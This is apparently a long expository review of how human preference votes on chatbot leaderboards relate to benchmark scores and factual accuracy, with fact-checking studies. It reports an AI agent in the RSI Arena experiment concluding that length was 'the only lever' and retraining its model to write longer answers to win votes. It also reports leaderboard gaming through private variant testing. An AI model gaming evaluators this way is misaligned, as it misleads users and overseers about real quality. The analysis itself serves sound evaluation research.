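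The experiment would not settle whether voters are right to reward markup. A review of 103 studies of teaching materials, which Zilinskas and colleagues cite, found that headings and emphasis helped people remember and apply what they had read. A site could test this by asking voters a question about the answer's content, or by formatting a false answer and leaving a true one plain. Bold text that helped voters understand true answers would count as part of helpfulness, but the same formatting could also threaten factuality by leading them to choose more false answers.

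For now, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that sites publish raw and adjusted rankings side by side. This seems right, because readers can tell from a large difference between the two that a model's position depends on presentation.

### Private tests before release

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names to see how voters like them. LMSYS (2024) publicly announced this practice in March 2024. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. A developer with more data can learn more about what Arena's visitors ask and like.

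Testing many variants inflates the best score even if the variants are equally good. With 1,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, a rating has a margin of error of about 21 points. If a developer tests 27 identical models with 1,000 votes each, the highest-rated one will on average appear about 22 points better than it is. That is most of the gap between first and tenth place on the November leaderboard.

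Arena's main protection against lucky scores is to collect new votes. Since September 2025 it has marked the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. This removes the part of the score that came from luck, but if a developer tests variants that really differ and releases the one voters like best, that model will keep its lead over one from a developer who tested only once.

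Arena lets every developer test several variants, within the limits of its system. It argues that companies test many versions privately anyway, and that public testing gives users a say. It also says that about 70% of each month's prompts are new, so no model can prepare for them, however many variants its developer tries. New prompts make it hard to memorise answers, but a developer can pick the best-liked of 27 variants without knowing the prompts in advance, and voters' general taste for friendly or well-formatted answers carries over from month to month.

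In April 2025 Meta advertised an Arena rating of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it in second place. The rating was for an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, a different model from the one it released for download. The released version later entered the leaderboard at about 32nd.

Later ratings still show a gap between the two versions of Maverick. In example results that LMArena published with its rating software, the experimental version ranks between an early Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the November 2026 leaderboard, those two models are 158th and 161st, and the released Maverick is 260th. Style control may explain part of this gap, since the example results don't appear to include it. Because Meta's two versions shared a name, a buyer who relied on the experimental version's rating would have got a model that voters liked much less.

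Arena now requires developers who want a rating before a model's public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. It removes the model from the leaderboard if it finds that they differ.

### Voters who become harder to please

Ratings also depend on the voters, whose standards can change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It includes only models whose versions stayed fixed, so any change in how voters judged a given pair of models had to come from the voters, their prompts or the site.

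For the same pair of models, the share of voters who called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose for all 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, from 15.5% overall to 23.3%. It also rose when the researchers followed the same voters over time, so changes in who voted don't fully explain the increase. People who started voting later were harsher from their first vote. The rise remained after the researchers controlled for the language, difficulty and content of the prompts.

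Meanwhile, the models on the site were getting much better. Chen and colleagues calculate that an average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet visitors called both answers bad in 19.4% of all comparisons at the start of the period and 20.6% at the end.

Rankings were more stable. In 2024 the share of "both bad" votes kept rising, but the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend. This stability supports using Bradley–Terry ratings, which depend on who wins. The rise in "both bad" votes is a problem for comparing satisfaction scores from 2023 and 2024, and for training a model on "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels from different years.

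The ratings may still drift, though, if voters choose "both bad" more often. Suppose the stronger of two models wins 70% of the votes that name a winner, and a site counts every "both bad" vote as half a win for each side. If the share of "both bad" votes rises from 15.5% to 23.3%, the stronger model's lead falls from 122 rating points to 110, even though neither model has changed. Chen and colleagues found that verdicts on other unchanged models can be used to estimate the drift and correct for it.

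### Odds between related models

A single rating per model also gives inaccurate odds for some pairs. The clearest example in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) is the large and small versions of Llama 3. The large version won 64.7% of their 7,797 direct contests, leaving out ties, but the two versions' results against other models imply only 60.3%. In rating points, the real lead was 105 and the implied lead was 73.

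The likely reason is that answers from related models share much of their wording and style, so the few remaining differences decide the vote and the better model wins more consistently. When two answers are very different, a voter's personal taste can outweigh a difference in quality. Bakshi and colleagues estimated that the log-odds between related models were larger than expected from their ratings by a factor of 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. A factor of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

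Newer votes from 2025 gave similar but less certain results. Correcting the odds hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, so the correction matters little to someone choosing among companies' models. It matters more to a developer checking whether a new version beats the old one, though direct votes between the two versions would answer that better than subtracting one rating from the other.

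### Income from the laboratories

Arena sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. It introduced the service in September 2025, and by June 2026 its annualized revenue had reached $100 million, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Customers include model laboratories and other businesses, which buy detailed analyses based on users' votes and conversations.

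This gives Arena a reason to keep large developers happy, and gives paying developers more information about what voters like. It is not evidence that Arena has changed a rating for a customer. Voters don't know which model they are judging, and Arena has published the code that turns votes into ratings.

Outsiders need the votes as well as the code to check the results. LMArena promised in its 2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy* to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 1, 2025. In its April 2026 policy, it promises only to share portions of the data periodically, although it still says that anyone can audit the leaderboard. With only some of the votes, researchers can test the method and look for large anomalies, but they can't reproduce every published rating or rule out selective omissions.

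## RSI Arena, where ten models met both benchmarks and voters

The Llama 2 study had only four models, which differed mainly in size. *RSI Arena*, an experiment from October 2026, improves on both points. Ten AI agents each trained a chat model from the same base model, so the models are about the same size and differ in how the agents trained them. The researchers scored all ten on the same 20 benchmarks and had people compare their answers blind. The benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, programming, instruction following and safety, but none measures fluency directly.

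### Ten models from one base

The base model was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has about 30 billion parameters and had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. The agents were language models from ten companies, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Each agent had up to six days to choose data and train the base model. The resulting models are named after their agents, so the Muse-trained model is the one Muse Spark 1.3 produced. NVIDIA's own chat version of the same base model, called NVIDIA Instruct, served as a reference, with its reasoning mode switched off.

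People voted for four days, online and at COLM 2026, a conference on language modelling. Voters could ask their own question or draw one from a bank taken mostly from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The researchers counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers, and dropped every vote from browsers that mostly failed this check. They also mixed in comparisons where one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of these 102 tests.

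Of 1,685 ordinary votes, 1,291 were kept: 1,003 for one of the answers, 159 ties and 129 for "both are bad". The ratings leave out comparisons where the models could search the web, so they are based on 795 votes, or about 14 for each pair of models. A typical rating has a margin of error of about 50 points. That is small enough to separate the best model from the worst, but not to separate the models in second to fifth place, which are only 36 points apart after style control. Some of the voters were presumably language model researchers, who may notice different faults from other users.

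To combine benchmarks with different scales, the researchers measured how far each model had moved from the base model towards NVIDIA Instruct:

progress = 100 × (model's score − base score) / (NVIDIA Instruct's score − base score).

On the science test GPQA Diamond, the base model scored 14.6, the Astra-trained model 46.0 and NVIDIA Instruct 66.0. The Astra-trained model's progress was therefore 61% of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA Instruct. A model's overall progress is its median progress over the 12 capability benchmarks on which NVIDIA Instruct led the base model by more than 10 points. Overall progress ranged from 32% for the Step-trained model to 76% for the Astra-trained one.

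### Which benchmarks agreed with the voters

Overall progress had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings, and 0.72 after style control. With ten models, any correlation between about −0.65 and 0.65 could be chance, and both are only slightly above that range. By a standard approximation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

The table shows how individual benchmarks correlate with the ratings before style control. The researchers report the correlations for WildBench, Arena-Hard, SciCode, GPQA, AIME and HMMT, and the other six are calculated from the published scores.

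| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 | Real users' requests, scored by a model judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | Hard requests from Chatbot Arena, scored by a model judge | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.77 |
| IFBench | Instructions that a program can check | 0.57 |
| AA-Omniscience | Facts, with a penalty for wrong answers | 0.30 |
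| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 0.26 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming | 0.22 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| MultiChallenge | Long conversations, scored by a model judge | 0.08 |
| HMMT February 2026 | Competition mathematics | −0.30 |
| MRCR v2 | Retrieval from very long texts | −0.49 |

Five of the 16 capability benchmarks had correlations above 0.65 (the fifth was BBEH, a reasoning test, at 0.75). If none of the 16 were related to the votes, fewer than one would fall outside the chance range on average, so luck is unlikely to explain all five.

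WildBench ranked 41 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order as the voters did. This fits the *WildBench* paper, which reported strong correlations with Chatbot Arena ratings in 2024, particularly among the top models. Among the seven models that voters rated highest in this experiment, WildBench's correlation with the voters' ratings is 0.93, while GPQA's is 0.46, down from 0.77 across all ten. GPQA requires a final line giving the chosen letter. The Step-trained model left it out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3, so part of GPQA's overall correlation comes from poorly rated models that failed to follow the format.

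WildBench may have succeeded partly because its prompts come from WildChat, like most of the voters' question bank. Its judge also scores whole answers, as voters do, and may likewise favor length and formatting. When style control removes some of the effect of these features from the human ratings, WildBench's correlation falls to 0.88. The researchers also found 292 of its 1,022 prompts in the agents' training data, though without reference answers. The prompts got there mostly through a public dataset that many of the agents used.

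MultiChallenge shows that using a model as the judge doesn't guarantee agreement with votes, though the ten models all scored between 13.0% and 17.0% on its 266 items, a range too narrow to rank them reliably. The two programming tests also gave very different results, so a benchmark's subject is a poor guide to whether it will match votes.

Arena-Hard's correlation is 0.67 by Kendall's tau, higher than the 0.58 that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found with their best anchor and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. They evaluated strong commercial and open models, which may be harder to rank than RSI Arena's ten training runs, which varied widely in quality.

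### Long reasoning and the mathematics tests

The Muse-trained model solved 20 of the 30 problems on AIME 2026, while the next best of the ten models solved six. Yet voters ranked the Muse-trained model ninth before style control and eighth after.

Muse Spark 1.3 had trained the model on long worked solutions, and it learned to reason at length before answering. Its correct answers on the two mathematics competitions took a median of 6,475 tokens of reasoning. The benchmarks allowed 32,768 tokens, with a second attempt at 65,536 if the model ran out. The voting site allowed only 2,048, and in 8.6% of the model's answers there, the reasoning used all of them and the site had to prompt it for a final answer. Voters couldn't see the reasoning, and the answers they did see were often short. Long reasoning also hurt the model on other benchmarks, because 19.2% of its answers across the whole suite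 reached even the 65,536-token limit.

This model accounts for much of the apparent lack of agreement on AIME. Without it, AIME's correlation with the human ratings rises from 0.10 to 0.45, though HMMT's only rises from −0.30 to −0.15. With nine models, neither of the new correlations is distinguishable from zero. Eight of the ten models also solved fewer than four AIME problems on average, so the test barely separated them. The results therefore don't establish that voters are indifferent to mathematical ability, especially as only 12% of their questions were about mathematics. They do show that a competition score can be a poor predictor of how much people will like a model when the benchmark allows it far more time than the product does.

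### How much of the agreement is length

The longer answer won 72% of the 999 decisive votes in which the answers differed in length. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when more than 6.7 times as long. Ranking the ten models by median answer length matches the voters about as well (0.78) as ranking by benchmark progress (0.73).

Some of this is probably a reaction to missing content. The DeepSeek-trained model came last, and 21% of its answers had fewer than 150 characters, too few to explain much. The figure for the Step-trained model was 24%.

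Style control raised the DeepSeek-trained model's rating by 91 points and lowered NVIDIA Instruct's by 88, but median length still had a correlation of 0.72 with the adjusted ratings. Either the adjustment is incomplete, or the agents whose models wrote longer answers also trained them better. The effects of length and formatting are also hard to separate using the votes. In the fitted model, lists and bold text both had larger effects than length, and the interval for length alone included zero.

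### Factuality scores and the voters' favourite

AA-Omniscience is the benchmark in the set that comes closest to factuality. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a set of 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, each with a short answer that only an expert would be likely to know. The model has no search tool, and the prompt tells it that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then marks each reply, and the score is

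100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

Partly correct answers and refusals add nothing to the score. A score of 0 can therefore mean that a model got half the questions right and half wrong, or that it refused them all. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, a model that always refused would have come fourth among the 36 tested.

On the 600 public questions, all ten models beat NVIDIA Instruct, which scored −72.5. Their scores ran from −66.5 for the Step-trained model to −45.2 for the Kimi-trained one. But the base model scored −56.7 before any of this training, and only the Kimi-trained and GLM-trained models beat that. The ten models' lead over NVIDIA Instruct therefore reflects its low score at least as much as any gain in factuality the agents produced. The base model's score may not reflect knowledge, either. The researchers say it did well on two safety tests because it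 seldom answered coherently, and incoherent replies may also have kept it from giving some wrong answers here.

Based on their scores, NVIDIA Instruct must have answered between 72.5% and 86% of the questions incorrectly, and the Kimi-trained model between 45% and 73%. So the Kimi-trained model almost certainly made fewer false claims, but we can't tell from the score whether it knew more or declined more often. The smallest leads over NVIDIA Instruct are about 6 points, roughly the margin of error for a single score on 600 questions.

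Voters nevertheless rated NVIDIA Instruct above all ten models before style control. After style control, only the Astra-trained model matched it, at 1,095 to 1,094. The tie is uncertain because NVIDIA Instruct joined the voting on the third day and its rating could be anywhere from 990 to 1,200, a range that includes the ratings of four more of the models. Among the ten, AA-Omniscience scores correlated with the ratings at 0.30 before style control and 0.36 after, neither clearly different from zero.

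The experiment shows that a model can get a high rating from voters despite a very poor record on hard factual questions. It does not show that voters preferred a model that told them more falsehoods. They never saw NVIDIA Instruct's answers to the benchmark's obscure questions, and only 13% of the questions they asked were requests for facts. The model may have been accurate enough on those.

Today's leading models can recall far more facts. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, which uses a newer version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 answers up to 79% of the questions correctly. The site also gives a hallucination rate, which is the share of a model's failures that were wrong answers rather than partial answers or refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but a small model called LFM3-1.7B has the third lowest, at 8%, probably more because it declined to answer than because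 it could recall many facts.

### Training on the voters' feedback

In the second stage, the researchers gave each agent its own model's comparisons, including the questions, both answers and the votes, and three more days to improve the model. A new arena then rated the revised models, using 1,096 of the 1,319 votes that passed the checks. NVIDIA Instruct was the only model in both arenas, so the researchers measured improvement by how much the gap between each model's style-controlled rating and NVIDIA Instruct's shrank.

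Voter ratings rose for eight of the ten models, and the median change was 28 points. Benchmark progress rose for six, with a median change of only 2 percentage points. The correlation between the two changes was −0.19, so models that gained more in voter ratings did not tend to improve more on benchmarks.

The DeepSeek-trained model had the largest gain with voters, 172 points, and gained 4 points on benchmarks. Its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. One agent had concluded from the votes that length was "the only lever" and rewrote its system prompt and training answers to encourage longer answers. But length doesn't explain every gain, since the Step-trained model rose by 98 points while its answers stayed the same length.

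The MiniMax-trained model gained 68 points with voters and lost 18 on benchmarks. Much of the loss came from formatting. Its GPQA score fell from 48.3 to 4.7, and 1,435 of its 1,584 answers lacked the final line that the scoring program looks for, up from 80 in the first stage. A person reading the answers would hardly mind the omission. But its score for following checkable instructions also fell, from 25.0 to 16.3, so the decline wasn't only an artefact of one test. MiniMax's agent had not trained on the votes, so its model's gain with voters can't have come from learning from them.

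WildBench still ranked the retrained models much as the voters did, with a correlation of 0.79 after style control, while the correlation for overall progress fell to 0.30. Part of that fall is to be expected, because the models had become more alike and their adjusted ratings now spanned 132 points instead of 208. But changes in even WildBench's scores correlated at only 0.26 with changes in the adjusted ratings, so a developer could not have relied on it to predict which models voters would like better after further training.

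On AA-Omniscience, five models improved and five got worse. These changes had a correlation of 0.60 with the changes in rating, so factuality and approval may have moved together. But a correlation of that size could still be due to chance, and only the GLM-trained model's score moved by more than 6 points, falling by 10. The Kimi-trained model again had the best score of the ten, and this time the lowest style-controlled rating.

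### What ten models and a few hundred votes can settle

The gains in the second stage all depend on NVIDIA Instruct's first rating, which is the least certain. If that rating was 28 points too high, the median gain disappears. Such an error would shift all ten changes equally, so it can't explain the correlation of −0.19. But the margins of error on a model's own two ratings typically combine to about 60 points, and seven of the ten changes were no larger than that. This noise pulls the correlation towards zero. With ten models, −0.19 is compatible with a true value from about −0.7 to 0.5.

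The style adjustment was unstable too. Between the two stages, the estimated effect of length more than doubled and the effect of bold text vanished. NVIDIA Instruct and the Astra-trained model had almost the same adjusted ratings, but in a short extra round after the second arena closed, voters judging the answers as written clearly preferred NVIDIA Instruct, which won 39 of the 65 contests between them and lost 18.

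The evidence is strongest for large differences. Detecting a gain of 172 points, like the DeepSeek-trained model's, would take about 15 direct votes between the old and new versions. Detecting a gain of 28 points would take about 590, and the first stage had only 795 votes for all 11 models. The researchers never put the old and new versions in the same arena. Each agent also trained its model only once, so a second run by the same agent might have produced a model that ranked differently.

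## Crowdworkers asked to find factual errors

It is unclear whether RSI Arena's voters noticed false claims, because nobody marked the errors in the answers they compared. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark errors in a set of texts and a separate group give the same texts overall ratings, then tested how far the ratings reflected the errors.

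### Ten kinds of error and one overall score

The 900 texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written by four language models and by people. Crowdworkers in the first group saw two texts at a time and answered yes or no for ten types of error. Their instructions were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The second group did not see the list of errors, and rated each text from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) by the criteria they thought important. The table gives the share of texts in which the first group marked each error, averaged over the five sources.

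| Error | What the rater looks for | Texts marked |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Claims that are false, whatever the request said | 6.0% |
| Inconsistency | Misrepresents information in the request | 5.7% |
| Relevance | Goes off topic | 5.2% |
| Repetition | Repeats items or phrases | 2.8% |
| Formatting | Ignores the required format or length | 2.6% |
| Refusal | Declines a reasonable request | 1.9% |
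| Contradiction | Contradicts itself | 1.6% |
| Fluency | Bad grammar or spelling | 1.1% |
| Scope | Acts like a person or offers to do what a chatbot can't | 0.7% |
| Harm | Unsafe or offensive | 0.3% |

Hosking and colleagues then used Lasso regression to estimate how many points each type of error took off the overall score. This method shrinks every estimate towards zero and sets the weakest to zero. Of the six types with nonzero estimates, refusal had the largest. Factuality and inconsistency had much smaller ones, even though raters marked them most often. The four types with estimates of zero, including fluency, were also the rarest.

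A weight of zero means little for such rare errors. In the usual form of the method, an error unrelated to the others gets a weight of about

d − 0.01 / (p(1 − p)),

or zero if that is negative. Here d is how much lower the average score is for texts with the error, p is the share of texts that have it, and 0.01 is the penalty the researchers chose. For fluency the formula subtracts about 0.9, so a grammatical error could have cost a text most of a point and still received no weight. It subtracts about 0.5 for refusal and 0.2 for factuality, so the penalty can't explain why refusal came out ahead.

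### An answer to a different question

As an attention check, the researchers sometimes replaced one of the two texts with the same model's answer to a different request. Raters gave the misplaced answer the lower score more than 97% of the time. They were also more likely to mark misplaced answers as factually wrong and as self-contradictory, although the swap made the answers irrelevant, not less true. Their marks for repetition, refusal and formatting did not change.

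Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression first and then find errors to match it. Some of the factuality marks might have a simpler explanation. If the request is about a lamp and the response describes a kettle, a rater could read "it holds two litres" as a false claim about the lamp. But that misreading would not explain marks for self-contradiction, so the general impression probably plays a part.

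Raters also agreed less about factuality than about refusal, with agreement beyond chance (Gwet's AC1) of 0.64 and 0.94 respectively. Hosking and colleagues call both good, but 0.64 is weaker than it sounds when errors are rare. Two raters who each marked 16% of texts at random as having factual errors would also reach 0.64. Combining four such raters by majority, with a tie counted as half an error, would mark about 7% of texts as having errors, close to the 6% in the study. The same calculation for refusal gives 0.2%, far below the actual 1.9%, so raters clearly recognised refusals. The factuality marks weren't entirely random, because they helped predict the other group's scores, but they may contain a lot of noise.

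Noise in the raters' error marks would lower factuality's weight in the regression. Suppose a fifth of the texts contain a false claim, and raters mark 6% of all texts, but half of those marks are wrong. Then 50% of the marked texts contain a false claim, but so do 18% of the unmarked ones, and the difference in scores between the two sets is only about a third of the real penalty for a false claim. The low weight is therefore good evidence that overall ratings are a poor way to detect factual errors, but weaker evidence that raters don't care about facts.

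### Confident and hesitant wording

In the second experiment, models wrote 1,500 new texts, most of them under a hidden instruction about style. The four instructions were to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic; to be authoritative and persuasive; to use simple language; and to use complex language. Crowdworkers again marked errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the texts themselves. Models told to be cautious refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% for models with no style instruction, so the table excludes refusals.

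| Style instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Even if all their marks were correct, crowdworkers found at most about a fifth of the errors in ordinary texts and a tenth of those in confident ones. In hesitant texts they may have found more than half. Judging by the crowdworkers' marks, confident texts would seem the most accurate, but the researchers found about twice as many errors in them as in hesitant ones. Hosking and colleagues suggest that hesitant texts had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

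The researchers' percentages correspond to only 6 errors in 48 hesitant texts and 14 in 57 confident ones, so the difference could be due to chance. The evidence is a little stronger that the gap between crowdworkers and researchers was wider for confident texts. It grew from about 5 percentage points for hesitant texts to 22 for confident ones, an increase of slightly more than two standard errors. The crowd's figures also combine several raters' marks, so an error that only one person found would usually not count.

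The researchers did the expert marking themselves, and they acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased. The models date from 2023, and newer ones make different mistakes. The second experiment left out fluency because fluency errors were so rare, so it didn't test whether raters notice bad grammar more readily than false claims.

Another group rated how assertive each text was, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher scores, because the instructions called assertiveness "persuasiveness", and a good answer is likely to be persuasive. But if raters reward a confident tone, training a model on their ratings could make its wrong answers more convincing.

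Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how tone affects whether people report errors. They planted errors in a model's explanations of moral judgements about images, so they didn't need experts to find them, and varied the tone by changing only words such as "perhaps" and "definitely". Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether it contained an error. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, but their trust in the model hardly changed with tone.

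These rates must include explanations with no planted error, because people flagged 58% of the flawed ones on average. Some of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms. But the drop was largest for explanations that left out a necessary step, so a confident tone does seem to make people miss some real errors. People found these omissions only 39% of the time, compared with 66% for invented details and 69% for contradictions. Moral judgements are harder to look up than facts, so the effect may be smaller for ordinary questions.

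### What people ask for and what they choose

People do say they want true answers. In PRISM, a dataset from late 2023, participants from 75 countries described how an AI should behave and then rated replies from 21 models. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, found that 49% of the 1,500 descriptions asked for truthfulness, about twice as many as asked for any other single thing. But some participants wanted expert consensus, while others wanted facts that experts or the public might dislike.

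*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that participants gave factuality an average importance of 88.7 out of 100, but their ratings showed less sign of this priority. Length, formatting and the language of refusal were at least as closely associated with the ratings as text features meant to capture the qualities participants had been asked about. Measuring such features doesn't establish whether a claim is true, so this result doesn't prove that participants ignored facts. Participants who gave a quality high priority did favour models that others perceived as strong on it, but a model can seem factual when it isn't.

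Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked the facts in a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations, spending up to 30 minutes on each claim. Most of the conversations were about recommendations, feelings or general questions, and only 12 answers made factual claims. Nine of those answers contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors. Two errors concerned health, and one of them understated the risk of dying from pregnancy in the United States.

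In two cases the user chose the answer with the most mistakes, which shows that preference ratings can favor the least accurate answer. This isn't evidence that users prefer errors, because someone choosing at random among four answers would pick the worst a quarter of the time. Users' knowledge made a difference. An expert on Italian comics questioned a model until it invented something, but another user dismissed correct answers about COVID vaccine safety as propaganda. With only 12 answers, the true share containing errors could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%, and the models are again from 2023.

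*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment with stronger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote true answers, false answers and refusals for the same questions, and 599 people saw a mixture of these, with one response to each question. People rated false answers as less accurate than true ones. On a five-point scale, their satisfaction was about 0.75 points lower for false answers than for true ones, and roughly 1.6 points lower for refusals than for false answers.

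As in Hosking and colleagues' regression, refusals lowered a model's ratings more than wrong answers did. Some of that penalty is deserved, because the questions had answers and the refusals didn't give them. But participants didn't have to act on what they read, and someone who did might have preferred a refusal to a false answer. Giving a reason for refusing raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when they were rare, but made no significant difference when they were frequent. Human ratings, like simple answer keys, can reward a model for guessing when it should admit ignorance.

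### Sources, explanations and practice

Letting crowdworkers search the web is evidently not enough to ensure that they find factual errors. Hosking and colleagues paid raters £0.60 to mark the errors in two texts, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour. The typical rater therefore spent less than three minutes checking both texts for every error on the list, which left little time to look up claims.

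Giving raters the relevant source can save time, but the form of the source matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles. On average, 30% of the details were false. One group had the full article, another had three relevant paragraphs, and a third had an AI's explanation. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

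| Aid | Time per answer | Accuracy | True answers accepted | False answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 98% | 40% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people with an AI explanation missed most of the false answers. They did well overall because they accepted nearly every answer and most were true. This was a harsh test of explanations, since the researchers told the AI to justify each answer but told participants that it would check them. An AI that had checked the answers might mislead people less. The task also measured faithfulness to an article rather than truth about the world.

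In the closest test of factuality itself, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked crowdworkers to use online research to check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). Individual workers agreed with labels from high-quality raters 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of several workers agreed 80.6% of the time. An AI checker with a search engine agreed 87.7% of the time.

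The researchers then tested different aids for workers on the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident. Seeing the AI's search results and selected quotations raised individual workers' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding its reasoning and verdict removed the benefit, because workers did better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong. Accuracy over all the sentences was highest, at 91.3%, when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and groups of workers with the evidence decided the rest.

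People also seem to value evidence when they have it. Participants in *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted fact-checking, treated the underlying evidence as the most important consideration. They consulted sources much more when the sources appeared beside the AI's output than when they had to follow a link.

The benefit of such aids may not last. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of workers, by then more practised, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing workers evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone. Workers may also have caught more errors because they spent longer on each sentence, averaging about 4.6 minutes across the later round's four experiments, compared with 2.4 minutes in the first round.

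## Automatic fact-checkers against human fact-checkers

A person can take several minutes to check a single sentence, and a long answer can contain dozens of claims, so researchers have built programs to do the checking. These programs need to be tested against human fact-checkers. Because people also make mistakes, someone has to work out which is right when the two disagree.

### From a long answer to a score

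Most of these programs follow the pattern that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out. A language model splits the answer into short statements that each contain one piece of information. For each statement, the program finds relevant passages in a trusted source, and another model decides whether the passages support it. The answer's score is

precision = supported claims / all claims.

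In one example, a sentence about the television career of the performer Ylona Garcia contains eight claims. Human checkers marked four as supported by Wikipedia, two as unsupported, and two as irrelevant because they only described shows she may not have appeared in. Irrelevant claims count against the score, so the sentence gets 50%.

Every claim has equal weight, and a claim is unsupported if the source contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The score excludes answers in which the model declines to respond, so a model can improve its score by declining when unsure.

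### FActScore and its freelancers

Min and colleagues had InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search assistant PerplexityAI write biographies of 183 people. Freelancers with fact-checking experience, who had passed a two-hour test, checked the claims against English Wikipedia at a cost of about $4 per biography. Pairs of freelancers who checked the same biography agreed on 88% to 96% of claims. Only 21% of their disagreements came from plain mistakes. Most were over debatable questions, such as whether Chadwick Boseman "was a producer" when he had produced one music video.

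The table compares the freelancers with two automatic checkers, one built on a small Llama model and the other on ChatGPT. The last two rows give each checker's F1 score for finding unsupported claims, which is high only if the checker finds most of them and raises few false alarms.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, freelancers | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Precision, Llama checker | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
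| Precision, ChatGPT checker | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| Finding unsupported claims, Llama checker | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |
| Finding unsupported claims, ChatGPT checker | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |

The ChatGPT checker was better at judging individual claims from all three systems, but the Llama checker came closer to the freelancers' overall score for two of the systems. Most of the ChatGPT checker's mistakes were accepting claims that Wikipedia didn't support. The Llama checker made more mistakes, but they partly cancelled out in the overall score.

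Min and colleagues report an error of less than 2 percentage points for the better checker on each system. Without human labels, nobody can tell which checker is better for a new model, and Min and colleagues recommend running both. Both checkers ranked the three systems correctly, though systems this far apart are fairly easy to rank.

The ranking of models is more stable than their scores. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt the method with open models and rescored biographies from ten language models. The new scores correlated at above 0.99 with the original automatic scores, but GPT-4's precision fell from 73% to 50%. Someone choosing between these models could use either version, but neither percentage is a reliable estimate of the share of GPT-4's claims that are true.

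### SAFE and the disputed claims

In 2024, Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics that call for answers several paragraphs long, and SAFE, a program for checking the answers. SAFE rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, drops irrelevant claims, and by default runs five Google searches on each of the rest. It agreed with the FActScore freelancers on 72% of about 16,000 claims they had already labelled. The researchers then checked 100 of the disputed claims with full access to the internet, and sided with SAFE on 76 and with the freelancers on 19.

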